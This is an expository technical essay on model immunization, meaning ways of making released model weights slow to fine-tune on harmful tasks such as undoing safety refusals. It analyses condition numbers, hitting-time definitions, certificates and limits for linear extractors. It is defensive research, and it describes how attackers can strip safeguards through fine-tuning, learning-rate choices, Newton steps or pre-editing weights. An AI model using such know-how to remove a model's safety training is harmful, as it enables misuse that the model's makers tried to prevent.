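# When Model Immunization Is Possible: Conditions for Making a Released Model Hard to Fine-Tune on Some Tasks but Not Others

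## Fine-tuning, convergence speed and the aim of immunization

Model immunization means changing a machine-learning model before its release so that it is hard to fine-tune on a chosen harmful task but stays useful elsewhere and can still learn other things. The harmful task might be imitating a living painter's style or, for a language model, answering requests that its makers trained it to refuse. The defender immunizes and releases the model, and the attacker then fine-tunes it on the harmful task. A benign task is any task on which the model should remain useful.

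A trained model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them to an input. Fine-tuning continues the training by adjusting the existing weights on new examples. Anyone who has the file can do this without the maker's permission or help, given examples of the behaviour they want and some computing time. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that current methods adapt a released model with a fraction of the resources needed to train one from scratch. *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) shows how little fine-tuning can be enough to bring back erased content, using copies of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. An earlier technique had erased one kind of object from each copy, such as parachutes or gas pumps. On average, a classifier recognized the erased object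 in 1.3% of the generated images before fine-tuning and in 45.5% after three passes over a small set of pictures.

Other safeguards do not help much once the weights are out. Input and output filters are separate software, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model themselves can switch them off. Nobody monitors a downloaded copy, and the maker cannot take it back. OpenAI reversed its April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights, which people download more than three million times a month by the same paper's count. Licences bind only people who respect them or whom a court can reach. Even a maker who restricts access may lose control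 of a model. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) note in *Self-Destructing Models* that the weights of Meta's Llama leaked despite an access policy.

That leaves the time before release, when the defender still controls the weights but cannot know which data or training procedure an attacker will choose. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the job onerous. Henderson and colleagues had earlier aimed for an attacker to do no better with the released model than by starting from scratch, counting the data, expertise and computing required. The computing depends on the number of fine-tuning steps, and for simple enough losses one can calculate beforehand how many will suffice.

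### Gradient descent on a bowl

The loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on a set of examples. It depends on the weights, so one can picture it as a landscape, with the weights as horizontal coordinates and the loss as height. The gradient at a point gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves a short way against it, again and again:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇f(wₜ)

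Here wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, ∇f for the gradient of the loss f, and η for the learning rate, which scales the length of each step.

Ma (2026), in *MIT 18.065*, a set of notes on a lecture about speeding up gradient descent, uses a bowl with only two weights:

f(w) = ½ (w₁² + b·w₂²), with b a small positive number

The bottom of the bowl is at (0, 0). The bowl rises steeply along w₁ and hardly at all along w₂, so its contour lines are long, thin ellipses. The gradient is (w₁, b·w₂), so one step of gradient descent multiplies w₁ by 1 − η and w₂ by 1 − ηb.

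If b = 0.01 and gradient descent starts at (1, 1) with a learning rate of η = 1, the first step takes w₁ to zero but w₂ only to 0.99. After a hundred steps, w₂ is still about 0.37. A larger learning rate would shrink w₂ faster, but the steep direction limits how large η can be. At η = 2.1, every step multiplies w₁ by −1.1, so w₁ alternates in sign and grows. With the learning rate limited in this way, the shallow direction determines how long convergence takes. The slowdown comes from the ratio between the two curvatures, so flattening the whole bowl evenly would not help the defender against an attacker who is free to choose η. Dividing the loss by ten and multiplying the learning rate by ten gives exactly the same steps.

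For a model with more weights, the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, holds this information. For the bowl above, it is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and b. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. For the Hessian of a bowl-shaped loss, they are the curvatures along the axes of the bowl. The condition number, written κ, is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. The thin bowl has κ = 1/b = 100. A round bowl has κ = 1, and gradient descent with the right learning rate reaches the bottom in one step.

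### How many steps are enough

The behaviour of the two-dimensional bowl carries over to a wider class of losses. A loss is strongly convex if its curvature stays above some positive number σmin in every direction and at every point. If the curvature also never exceeds some σmax, then κ is σmax/σmin, the ratio that *Lectures on optimization* (2026) gives as the condition number of a function. For such a loss, gradient descent with the constant learning rate 1/σmax satisfies

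‖wₜ − w⋆‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w⋆‖²

where w⋆ is the optimum, the point of lowest loss. In words, the squared distance to the optimum shrinks by at least the factor 1 − 1/κ at every step.

The proof is short for a quadratic loss. Along an axis with curvature c, one step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − c/σmax, as in the bowl. Since c lies between σmin and σmax, this factor is between 0 and 1 − 1/κ, so each step multiplies the total distance by at most 1 − 1/κ. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) extends the argument to strongly convex losses in general. The quadratic argument gives a slightly stronger bound than the theorem, because it shows that each step multiplies the squared distance by at most (1 − 1/κ)², while the theorem is usually stated with the weaker factor 1 − 1/κ.

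The right-hand side falls to one hundredth of its starting value when t is about κ ln 100, or roughly 4.6κ steps. That is about 460 steps at κ = 100 and about 46,000 at κ = 10,000.

These counts somewhat overestimate the steps needed. In the bowl with b = 0.01, a start on the shallow axis needs about 230 steps, half of the 460. *Convex Optimization* (2014) shows that a larger learning rate, 2/(σmin + σmax), replaces κ in the count with (κ + 1)/4, which would reduce the 46,000 to about 11,500. Even with these refinements, a condition number a hundred times larger still means about a hundred times as many steps in the bound. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) builds on this relationship. If the defender can give the harmful task a large κ and the benign task a small one, gradient descent should be slow on the first and fast on the second.

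The bound is an upper bound on the remaining error, so it guarantees that 46,000 steps are enough for an attacker to reach the target error, but not that the attacker needs that many. For instance, gradient descent that starts on the steep axis of the bowl reaches the bottom in one step at η = 1, however large κ is. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) takes this caution as the starting point of its own theory. The count also applies only to gradient descent with a constant learning rate, and an attacker can use a different method.

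### Which weights the attacker trains

How well the bowl describes a real attack depends on which weights the attacker changes. One can usually divide a neural network into a feature extractor, which turns an input such as a photograph into a list of numbers called features, and a last linear layer, which computes an answer from weighted sums of the features. In linear probing, the attacker freezes the feature extractor and trains only a new last layer. People also use this method for ordinary purposes, especially when they have too little data to train a whole model.

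Linear probing with a squared-error loss fits the theory very well. Suppose that the feature extractor is itself linear, a matrix θ. Stack the attacker's inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the desired answers as the rows of Y. The attacker then looks for the last layer w that minimizes

‖(Xθ)w − Y‖²

This is linear least squares, which the course notes *Convex Quadratics I* present as a key example of a quadratic bowl. For a data matrix D, the matrix DᵀD describes the bowl. Here D is Xθ, so the Hessian is θᵀXᵀXθ up to a constant factor. It does not contain w or Y, so the curvature is the same at every point the attacker passes through and depends only on the attacker's inputs and on θ, which the defender chose before release. The defender can therefore influence the curvature by choosing θ, but that choice also affects every benign user who probes the model, because they work with the same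 θ.

The formula also explains the word "non-zero" in the definition of κ. If some features are redundant, w can move in some directions without changing the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so the loss is not strongly convex. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems* shows that a similar bound still holds: each step multiplies the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss by at most 1 − 1/κ, with κ computed from the smallest non-zero curvature.

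In full fine-tuning, the attacker trains all the weights, including the feature extractor. Very little of the analysis above is then guaranteed to hold, because the loss of a deep network is generally not convex, its Hessian changes as the weights move, and the attacker is now changing θ, which the defender had set. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) falls between linear probing and full fine-tuning. It keeps the original weight matrices and adds to each selected one a correction AB, the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a correction of rank 4, the attacker trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The choice of method also affects how much compute the attacker needs. A step of linear probing takes little compute, so 46,000 of them may deter nobody, whereas the same number of steps of full fine-tuning on a large model is a real expense.

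### From self-destructing models to IMMA

The idea of building resistance into the weights is older than the name "immunization". In 2022 Henderson and colleagues proposed "task blocking", and called models "self-destructing" if they resist adaptation to a harmful task without losing their intended use. They described two ways for a defender to hinder an attacker: making the model need more examples to learn the harmful task, or making training on that task converge more slowly. Their experiment concerned the number of examples. They defined slower convergence, which a condition number can describe, but left its study to later work.

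Their algorithm simulates the attack while it trains the defence. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps. An outer loop then changes the original weights so that this fine-tuning would work poorly, while also training the model on the benign task. Henderson and colleagues tested it on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies whose pronouns they had replaced with "they". The benign task was to name the person's profession, and the harmful one was to guess their gender. A simulated attacker, who could try 50 combinations of training settings, did about as well from the blocked model as from random weights. Sixteen inner-loop steps were enough to achieve this, although the attacker took up to 1,000. An older method, which tries to remove gender information from the model's features without simulating fine-tuning, made no apparent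 difference. This was a small test on one pair of tasks, but it suggests that a defender has to plan for how fine-tuning will change the weights, and that hiding the information in the current weights is not enough.

Zheng and Yeh brought the approach to text-to-image models and introduced the term immunization for it. Artists could already protect their work with tools that add faint disturbances to an image, so that a model fine-tuned on it learns the wrong thing. That puts the burden on every artist, and Zheng and Yeh wanted to move it to whoever releases the model. Their method, IMMA, is a two-level optimization:

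maximize L(θ, φ⋆) over θ, where φ⋆ is the φ that minimizes L(θ, φ)

Here, L is the loss of a given fine-tuning method on images of the harmful concept, φ is the set of weights the attacker trains, and θ is the set of released weights the defender adjusts. At the lower level, the attacker chooses φ to minimize L, given the defender's θ. At the upper level, the defender looks for a θ for which even this minimum loss is high. Much research on meta-learning looks for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, whereas IMMA looks for weights from which it learns the harmful concept poorly. The lower level is necessary. When Zheng and Yeh dropped it and simply increased the loss on the harmful concept, the model produced poor images even after fine-tuning on an unrelated concept.

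Solving the lower level fully in every round would take too much computation, so IMMA approximates it with a single gradient step and carries the attacker's weights over from one round to the next. It changes only the cross-attention layers, the parts of the network that combine the text prompt with the image. Zheng and Yeh tested it against LoRA, DreamBooth and Textual Inversion, mostly with one harmful concept at a time. The last two methods teach a model a new subject from a few pictures. They judged success by comparing images from models with and without IMMA after equal amounts of fine-tuning.

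Such a comparison can show that an attacker fell behind on a particular concept. It doesn't set a threshold at which a model counts as immunized, and it can't be used to predict whether a suitable θ exists for a given pair of harmful and benign tasks. In 2025, Zheng and Yeh, joined by Bai and Bullins, identified two open problems: how to define an immunized model, and when immunization is possible.

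## Definitions of an immunized model

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) listed four conditions for an immunized language model and tied them to the resources available to the attacker. A 2025 definition uses the condition number, and a 2026 definition counts the attacker's update steps. These definitions measure the difficulty of fine-tuning in different ways, so a model can meet one and fail another.

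### Four conditions and a budget

Rosati and colleagues start from a safety-trained language model. The attacker fine-tunes it on harmful prompts paired with answers it would normally refuse to give. The attacker has enough examples and the budget for a limited number of training steps, but not for training a language model from scratch. The defender defines harm by choosing a measure, such as a toxicity classifier's score, and a threshold φ, the highest score the defender will accept.

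The condition on the attack is resistance, which has a strong and a weak form. A strongly resistant model never scores above φ, however long the attacker trains. A weakly resistant model may cross φ eventually, and the defender tries to delay this until the attacker's budget runs out. A model that crosses φ after 3,000 steps withstands an attacker limited to 1,000 steps but not one with 5,000, so calling a model weakly resistant means little without naming the budget. The strong form is unclear because its verbal definition covers an unlimited number of steps, while its formula covers only those within the attacker's budget. A model could therefore satisfy the formula and still cross φ one step after the budget ends.

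Generalization means that a defence built with one set of harmful examples should also hold against a set that shares none of them, since the defender doesn't know what data the attacker will use. In the easier, in-domain case, both sets contain the same kind of data, such as toxic text. In the cross-domain case, the defender may have used toxic text while the attacker trains on harmful questions and answers. Rosati and colleagues leave open how much cross-domain protection is realistic.

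The other two conditions protect ordinary users. Stability requires that the model perform about as well as before on harmless tasks, and the accompanying guidelines add that it should not become easier to trick with adversarial prompts. Trainability requires that fine-tuning on a harmless data set reach a similar result in a similar number of steps, within a tolerance ε. This condition is optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune still prevents attackers from doing so. But Rosati and colleagues point out that people with harmless purposes would then have a reason to undo the defence.

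One option in the guidelines is to set φ to the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. A looser option requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. Rosati and colleagues accept the looser test as a research goal but don't consider a model that passes it to be really defended. Zheng and Yeh made this looser kind of comparison between image generators with and without IMMA.

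The four conditions are also vague about the attacker. They assume supervised fine-tuning, which leaves out reinforcement learning and direct editing of the weights, and they don't specify the optimizer or the learning rate. Those appear only in the guidelines, which recommend trying learning rates from too low for any learning up to high enough to ruin the model. Li and colleagues' 2026 list of requirements instead requires the defence to hold against "any feasible adaptation strategy". That covers every attacker, but someone still has to define what is feasible, which again means setting the attacker's budget.

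### A definition based on the condition number

The definition by Zheng and colleagues needs neither a budget nor a measure of harm. It applies to linear probing with a squared-error loss, on top of a linear feature extractor θ that produces as many features as there are inputs. Let Kₕ = XᵀX for the harmful inputs, and Kₚ the same for the inputs of the pre-training task, the one benign task in the definition. These are the data covariance matrices, and they record how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. The Hessian for probing is then H = θᵀKθ, with Kₕ or Kₚ in the place of K. If θ is the identity matrix, which amounts to probing the raw inputs, the Hessian is just K. The extractor θ is immunized if

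(a) κ(θᵀKₕθ) ≫ κ(Kₕ)

(b) κ(θᵀKₚθ) ≤ κ(Kₚ)

(c) with θ frozen, the lowest achievable loss on the pre-training task is about as low as with θ free to change.

The extractor must make the harmful task much slower to learn than it is from raw inputs, but must not slow down learning of the pre-training task or spoil performance on it. Which θ meet these conditions depends on how Kₕ and Kₚ are related, and for some pairs no θ does.

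A linear model satisfies condition (c) whenever θ is invertible, because any last layer w that works on the raw inputs has a counterpart θ⁻¹w that gives the same outputs from the features. An attacker can use the same substitution, so the best harmful solution remains exactly as good as before and only takes longer to reach. A model can therefore satisfy this definition through an invertible θ and still have no strong resistance.

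Zheng and colleagues give no number for the sign ≫, so their definition doesn't specify how much longer fine-tuning must take. By the rule of thumb of 4.6κ steps, increasing κ from 50 to 500 raises the number of steps from 230 to 2,300. Without a limit on the number of steps available for fine-tuning, we can't tell whether this tenfold increase is enough.

Condition (b) covers a single benign task, and other benign tasks may fare differently. Suppose θ = diag(0.1, 1), which shrinks the first input to a tenth and leaves the second unchanged, and Kₚ = diag(100, 1). The entries of θ enter the Hessian squared, so the Hessian becomes diag(1, 1), and κ falls from 100 to 1. For a different benign task whose inputs vary mostly in the second direction, with covariance diag(1, 100), the same extractor gives diag(0.01, 100), and κ rises from 100 to 10,000. The definition allows this. The trainability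 requirement in the 2024 conditions is broader because it covers an arbitrarily chosen harmless data set, and Li and colleagues ask for adaptability to tasks unrelated to the harmful capability. Both wordings leave open what happens to benign tasks that resemble the harmful one, such as learning to paint landscapes when the defender wants to block one landscape painter's style.

The definition also assumes that the attacker uses gradient descent. Newton's method, which uses the Hessian as well as the gradient, minimizes a quadratic loss in one step whatever κ is. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* had named Newton's method as a suitable test for defences that rely on the attacker using gradients. An exact Newton step takes too much computation on a large network, but it is routine for a linear probe with a few hundred features.

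Even against plain gradient descent, κ leaves out an important factor, the harmful labels. They do not enter into H, but they determine where the bottom of the bowl lies. In the thin bowl from the previous section, an attacker who starts from w = (0, 0) needs only one step if the labels depend only on the feature along the steep axis. If they depend only on the other feature, the attacker must make the whole slow approach along the shallow axis, even though κ is the same.

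A model can also stop the attacker and still fail the definition. Let Kₕ = diag(50, 1) and let the extractor discard the second input, with θ = diag(1, 0). The Hessian is then diag(50, 0). Since κ ignores zero singular values, it drops from 50 to 1, the best possible value for an attacker. But if the harmful task depends on the second input, linear probing can never learn it from these features. Condition (a) misses this because it measures only how fast the attacker approaches the best available solution, not how good that solution is.

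### The relative immunization ratio

To compare methods by a single number, Zheng and colleagues define the relative immunization ratio, or RIR:

RIR = [κ(θᵀKₕθ) / κ(Kₕ)] ÷ [κ(θᵀKₚθ) / κ(Kₚ)]

The first bracket is the factor by which θ changes κ on the harmful task, and the second is the same factor for the pre-training task. The first should be large and the second small, and an immunization counts as effective if RIR ≫ 1.

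Any extractor that satisfies (a) and (b) has a large RIR, but a large RIR does not guarantee that both conditions hold, because a ratio can be large when both of its parts are small. With Kₚ = diag(100, 1) and θ = diag(0.1, 1) again, and the harmful covariance Kₕ = diag(50, 1), κ on the pre-training task falls from 100 to 1, a factor of 0.01. On the harmful task the Hessian becomes diag(0.5, 1), so κ falls from 50 to 2, a factor of 0.04. The RIR is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4. By this score the extractor has immunized the model, but it has also made the attacker's work much easier, cutting the estimated number of steps from 230 to about 9.

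A more extreme version of the example makes the RIR much greater than 1, while the harmful task still becomes easier. With Kₚ = diag(10,000, 1), Kₕ = diag(200, 1) and θ = diag(0.01, 1), the pre-training κ falls from 10,000 to 1 and the harmful κ falls from 200 to 50, which gives an RIR of 2,500 instead of 4.

The opposite error is also possible, because the ratio can exceed 1 even when the benign task has become harder. In one of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, a baseline method quadrupled κ on the benign task and still scored 3.3, while elsewhere they count another baseline as successful at about 1.5. They print both factors next to each ratio, so readers can check. Checking condition (a) would reveal the first error and checking condition (b) the second, so the problem is with the ratio, not the definition it summarizes.

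For non-linear deep networks, Zheng and colleagues change the baseline, so that each factor compares κ after immunization with κ for the same network before it, instead of κ for the raw inputs. This comparison is more useful to a defender, since an ordinary trained network may already be easier or harder to probe than raw pixels. But it also means that an RIR for a linear extractor and one for a deep network measure different things. The RIR for a deep network is also an estimate, averaged over 20 random groups of 100 training examples each to save memory. A Hessian from 100 examples has at most 100 non-zero singular values, while the networks they used have several hundred features, so the smallest non-zero value in such a group need not be close to the one an attacker with the full data set would face.

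### Hitting time

What the defender cares about in the end is how long the attacker takes to get a harmful model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define resistance directly in those terms. They first fix an attack protocol A, which states the weights the attacker trains, the optimizer, the rule for the step size and any random sampling of examples. The hitting time is then

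τ(θ; A) = the smallest t at which the expected loss on the attacker's data, after t updates, is at most ε

and it is infinite if the loss never gets that low. Here θ stands for all the released weights. This is weak resistance with the attacker written into the formula.

The thin bowl, with loss ½(w₁² + 0.01·w₂²) and a κ of 100, shows that a large κ doesn't guarantee a long hitting time. From (1, 1), where the loss is 0.505, one step at a learning rate of 1 reaches (0, 0.99), where the loss is 0.0049. That step cuts the loss by 99% but only halves the squared distance to the optimum. The hitting time is 1 if harm begins at a loss of 0.01, and 195 if it begins at 0.0001. A large κ slows the last stretch of training, which helps the defender only if the model isn't already harmful by then. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, list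 three common measures of an optimizer's progress: the distance to the optimum, the loss and the size of the gradient. In this bowl the gradient also shrinks by about 99% in the first step, so the attack looks slow only when progress is measured by distance.

Nguyen and colleagues call a large condition number "necessary but not sufficient" for slow convergence. The bowl example shows that it is not sufficient, but it is necessary only if the attacker can choose the learning rate freely. In a round bowl with a curvature of 0.01 in every direction, κ is 1, but an attacker limited to a learning rate of 1 gets at most 1% closer to the minimum with each step. Immunization is therefore better defined by convergence time, which κ helps predict under particular assumptions about the attack.

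The hitting-time definition also has gaps. The threshold ε is a level of loss on the attacker's own examples, which a model can memorize without getting better at the harmful task in general, so someone has to establish what loss corresponds to harmful behaviour. The definition also averages the loss over the random choices in an attack, so an attacker who trains several copies and keeps the best may reach the threshold sooner. It does not cover benign training, so a model that nobody can train for anything has an infinite hitting time. Rosati and colleagues do provide for stability by allowing a limit on how much general usefulness the released model may lose. The same limit can apply to the attack, so that an attacker who ruins the model's other abilities does not count as successful.

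### Certificates for one attacker and for many

Running one attack and counting its steps gives the hitting time for that attack only. A certificate is a proven lower bound on the hitting time. The defender computes it from some property of the released weights, and it must hold for every release and every attack data set in a stated class. Rosati and colleagues call a certificate attack-relative if it covers a single protocol. A robust certificate covers a whole family of protocols, so it cannot exceed the hitting time of the fastest attack in the family. A bound of one step is trivial, because any model that starts above the threshold needs at least one step.

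In the thin bowl, with the threshold at 0.0001, the number of steps that can be guaranteed depends heavily on the family of attackers. Against a constant learning rate of 1, the hitting time is 195. For the family of all constant learning rates, the hitting time is provably at least 97, because at a rate of 2 or more w₁ never shrinks, and at any lower rate w₂ shrinks by less than 2% per step. The best constant rate, about 1.94, takes 101 steps. If the family also includes attackers who change the rate between steps, no certificate can exceed two steps, because a first step at a rate of 1 sets w₁ to zero and a second at a rate of 100 sets w₂ to zero.

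A certificate of either kind must give a lower bound on the number of steps needed, so the convergence bound with κ doesn't qualify because it is an upper bound. Rosati and colleagues make the same point about their own bound, which shows when recovery is fast. κ alone also can't yield a useful certificate for a class of releases that includes bowl-shaped losses with a starting point on the steep axis.

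Attackers may also alter the weights before training. Rosati and colleagues give the example of a model with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by ab and should learn to return the input unchanged, where every input is 1 or −1. At (a, b) = (0, 1), the model outputs zero, and a single gradient step at a learning rate of 1 takes it to (1, 1), a perfect solution. At (0, 0), it also outputs zero, but the gradient is zero, so plain gradient descent never moves and the hitting time is infinite. An attacker who first sets b to 1 leaves the outputs unchanged and can then reach the solution in one step. Hitting time counts only the updates after such preparation, so a certificate about the attacker's total effort has to state the effort of preparation separately.

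How wide the family needs to be depends on the purpose. In their February paper on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", in which the defender wants to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. A certificate for the usual fine-tuning procedures and settings might be enough to prevent accidents. It gives little assurance against a motivated attacker unless the family includes what that attacker would try. Neither regime covers someone who can train a model from scratch or distil the released one by training a new model to imitate its outputs.

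### What a complete definition must specify

Published results are hard to compare while these choices remain implicit. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for open-weight language models, notes that work on tamper resistance varies in its attacks, threat models and metrics. It also cites an assessment that defences often claim to resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other researchers put the state of the art at several hundred. A definition that allows two groups to check the same claim would have to state:

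- the harmful task, and the point at which the attacker has succeeded, with a measure, a threshold and the data on which to apply them;
- the attacks it covers, including the weights the attacker may train, the optimizers, the learning rates, the source of the harmful data and any changes to the weights before training;
- the attacker's budget and its unit, such as update steps or computing time, and whether preparation and failed attempts count towards it;
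- the baseline for comparison, which might be raw inputs, the model before immunization or a model with random weights;
- the benign tasks on which the model must keep its performance, and the largest acceptable loss;
- the benign tasks that must remain trainable, and how much slower their training may become;
- whether the claim rests on a proof or on a measurement, and whether it holds for every release and every run, on average, or with a stated probability.

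## Theory for linear models: when only the harmful task can be made hard

In a linear model, the harmful task and the pre-training task use the same matrix θ, so a defender who changes θ to slow down one usually affects the other. The condition-number definition requires a θ that makes linear probing much slower on the harmful inputs and no slower on the pre-training inputs. For some pairs of data sets, no such θ exists. Whether one exists depends on how much the harmful inputs vary compared with the pre-training inputs in each direction. Zheng and colleagues instead point to the angles between the directions in which the two sets of inputs vary. Those angles matter, but some pairs with the least favourable angles still allow substantial immunization.

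### The explanation by angles

As in the definition, the attacker trains only a last layer on top of a square matrix θ. The Hessian is θᵀKθ, where K is the covariance matrix Kₕ or Kₚ.

The singular value decomposition expresses any square matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, where either rotation may include a reflection. The extractor θ therefore takes each input's components along perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, …, and multiplies them by s₁, s₂, …. The last rotation combines the results into features and doesn't affect κ. A covariance matrix also has perpendicular directions q₁, q₂, …, along which the inputs vary by the amounts γ₁, γ₂, ….

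Proposition 3.2 of Zheng and colleagues combines the two. It gives the singular values of the Hessian as

σᵢ = Σⱼ (sᵢ (uᵢᵀqⱼ) √γⱼ)²

Here uᵢᵀqⱼ is the cosine of the angle between uᵢ, a direction that θ measures, and qⱼ, a direction in which the data vary. The sum is the variation of the inputs along uᵢ, multiplied by the square of the stretch sᵢ. If θ stretches a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, the curvature there becomes very large.

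Zheng and colleagues conclude from this formula that the strength of the immunization depends on the angles between the singular vectors of Kₚ and those of Kₕ. For example, the two sets of singular vectors may coincide when sorted by singular value, so that both data sets share the direction in which they vary most, the direction in which they vary second most, and so on. They state that no θ can then maximize κ on the harmful task and minimize it on the pre-training task at the same time. They also give this "relative angle" as the answer on their slide about when immunization is possible.

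### An error in the formula

The proposition's formula for the singular values is not correct in general. Leaving aside the last rotation, the Hessian has the entry sᵢsₖ·uᵢᵀKuₖ in row i and column k. The formula gives the diagonal entries, where i = k, and these are the singular values if every other entry is zero, but usually not otherwise.

An example with two inputs shows the difference. Let θ = diag(2, 1), and let K have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The Hessian then has the rows (8, 2) and (2, 2). The formula gives singular values of 8 and 2, so κ = 4. The true singular values are 5 ± √13, or about 8.61 and 1.39, so κ is about 6.2.

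The proof in the appendix divides each row of a matrix by its length and then wrongly treats the resulting rows as orthonormal. Orthonormal rows must also be perpendicular, but in this example they meet at 60 degrees. The proof also multiplies two factors in the wrong order, which is easy to fix. The version that Zheng and colleagues published in the conference proceedings contains the same formula and proof.

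The formula can even give two answers for the same Hessian. Let θ be the identity matrix, the baseline in the definition, and keep the same K. Since the identity stretches nothing, any perpendicular directions can serve as its singular vectors. The formula gives 2 and 2, so κ = 1, if we choose the coordinate axes, but it gives the correct values, 3 and 1, if we choose the singular vectors of K.

For invertible matrices, the formula can underestimate κ but never overestimate it, because the diagonal entries of a Hessian like this one lie between its smallest and largest singular values. The formula is exact when θ measures the inputs along the directions in which they vary. It can be exact on both tasks only if Kₚ and Kₕ share all their directions, which leaves no intermediate angles for it to describe. The mistake doesn't affect the reported experiments, where Zheng and colleagues compute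 κ from the Hessian, but it leaves the question of when immunization is possible without a proven answer.

### An exact limit

A short calculation settles the question for this setting. This calculation and its consequences below go beyond what Zheng and colleagues prove, but use only standard matrix facts. Suppose Kₚ and Kₕ are positive definite, meaning both sets of inputs vary at least a little in every direction, and θ is invertible. Let Hₚ = θᵀKₚθ and Hₕ = θᵀKₕθ be the two Hessians.

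Take any direction w in which an attacker could change the last layer, and compare the harmful curvature along w with the benign curvature:

wᵀHₕw / wᵀHₚw = vᵀKₕv / vᵀKₚv, where v = θw

The right-hand side is a variance ratio, which compares how much the harmful inputs and the pre-training inputs vary along v. The defender's choice of θ determines which v corresponds to each w, but as w ranges over all directions, so does v. The smallest and largest variance ratios, r_min and r_max, therefore depend only on the data.

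In every direction, the harmful curvature is at least r_min times and at most r_max times the benign curvature. The steepest harmful curvature is thus at most r_max times the steepest benign one, and the shallowest harmful curvature is at least r_min times the shallowest benign one. Dividing the first bound by the second gives

κ(Hₕ) ≤ κ(G) · κ(Hₚ), where κ(G) = r_max / r_min

G is the matrix Kₚ^(−1/2) Kₕ Kₚ^(−1/2), and r_max and r_min are its largest and smallest singular values. Kₚ^(−1/2) is the symmetric positive definite matrix whose square is the inverse of Kₚ.

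This limit cannot be lowered, because θ = Kₚ^(−1/2) reaches it. With this θ, Hₚ is the identity matrix, so κ(Hₚ) = 1, and Hₕ equals G. The operation, which statisticians call whitening, rescales the pre-training inputs so that they vary equally in all directions.

The definition also allows κ on the pre-training task to stay as high as it was on the raw inputs, which gives the defender more room. After whitening, the defender can rotate the features so that they line up with the directions of G, and then stretch the feature with the highest variance ratio by √κ(Kₚ). This brings κ on the pre-training task back up from 1 to κ(Kₚ), and κ on the harmful task rises from κ(G) to κ(Kₚ)·κ(G). By the limit above, it cannot go any higher while κ(Hₚ) is at most κ(Kₚ). A defender can therefore satisfy the definition with κ on the harmful task at least F times its value on the raw inputs exactly when

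κ(Kₚ) · κ(G) ≥ F · κ(Kₕ)

The condition on pre-training performance holds because θ is invertible. The largest possible F is κ(Kₚ)·κ(G)/κ(Kₕ). This maximum is at least 1, since θ can always be left as the identity.

The same expression is also the highest possible relative immunization ratio (RIR), and whitening attains it. So in the linear case, the defender can get the best possible RIR from one matrix square root, without training or looking at the harmful data. But the harmful task can become easier even at the best RIR, as in the earlier example with Kₚ = diag(100, 1) and Kₕ = diag(50, 1). That example used the whitening extractor, so its RIR of 4 is the best possible for this pair. The largest F is also 4, but the defender needs a different extractor to get it. With θ = diag(0.1, 10), κ rises from 50 to 200 on the harmful task and stays at 100 on the pre-training task. In this setting,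 a high RIR means that some θ would immunize the model to that degree, though not necessarily the θ that achieved the ratio.

### Four pairs of tasks

Four pairs with two inputs each illustrate the limit. The last column gives the largest factor by which a defender can raise κ on the harmful task without raising it on the pre-training task.

| Pre-training Kₚ | Harmful Kₕ | κ(Kₚ) | κ(Kₕ) | κ(G) | Largest F |
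|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(100, 1) | diag(300, 3) | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| diag(100, 1) | diag(1, 100) | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| diag(100, 1) | diag(2, 1) | 100 | 2 | 50 | 2,500 |
| diag(2, 1) | diag(100, 1) | 2 | 100 | 50 | 1 |

When the covariances are proportional, as in the top row, immunization as defined is impossible. Hₕ is three times Hₚ whatever θ the defender chooses, so the two tasks always have the same κ. This happens whenever both tasks use the same inputs and differ only in their labels. The 2022 experiment by Henderson and colleagues comes close to this case, since it used profession and gender as labels for the same kind of biographies. Their positive result doesn't contradict the limit, because their model was a non-linear network and they measured the number of examples rather than κ. But a linear defence that works through κ alone could not have made one task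 harder than the other.

The second row is the most favourable for the defender. The pre-training inputs vary mostly in one direction and the harmful inputs mostly in the other. Whitening with θ = diag(0.1, 1) lowers κ on the pre-training task from 100 to 1 and raises it on the harmful task from 100 to 10,000. The bound on the number of steps for the harmful task becomes about a hundred times larger, while the pre-training task needs only a few steps. If the defender accepts a κ of 100 on the pre-training task, κ on the harmful task can reach a million.

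In the third row, both data sets vary most in the first direction and least in the second, so their singular vectors coincide, which is supposed to prevent immunization. Yet θ = diag(0.1, 10) turns Kₚ into diag(1, 100) and Kₕ into diag(0.02, 100). κ on the pre-training task stays at 100, while κ on the harmful task rises from 2 to 5,000. The extractor leaves the pre-training bowl as thin as before, but along the other axis, and makes the nearly round harmful bowl extremely thin. Whitening alone would lower κ on the pre-training task to 1, the lowest possible value, and still raise κ on the harmful task from 2 to 50.

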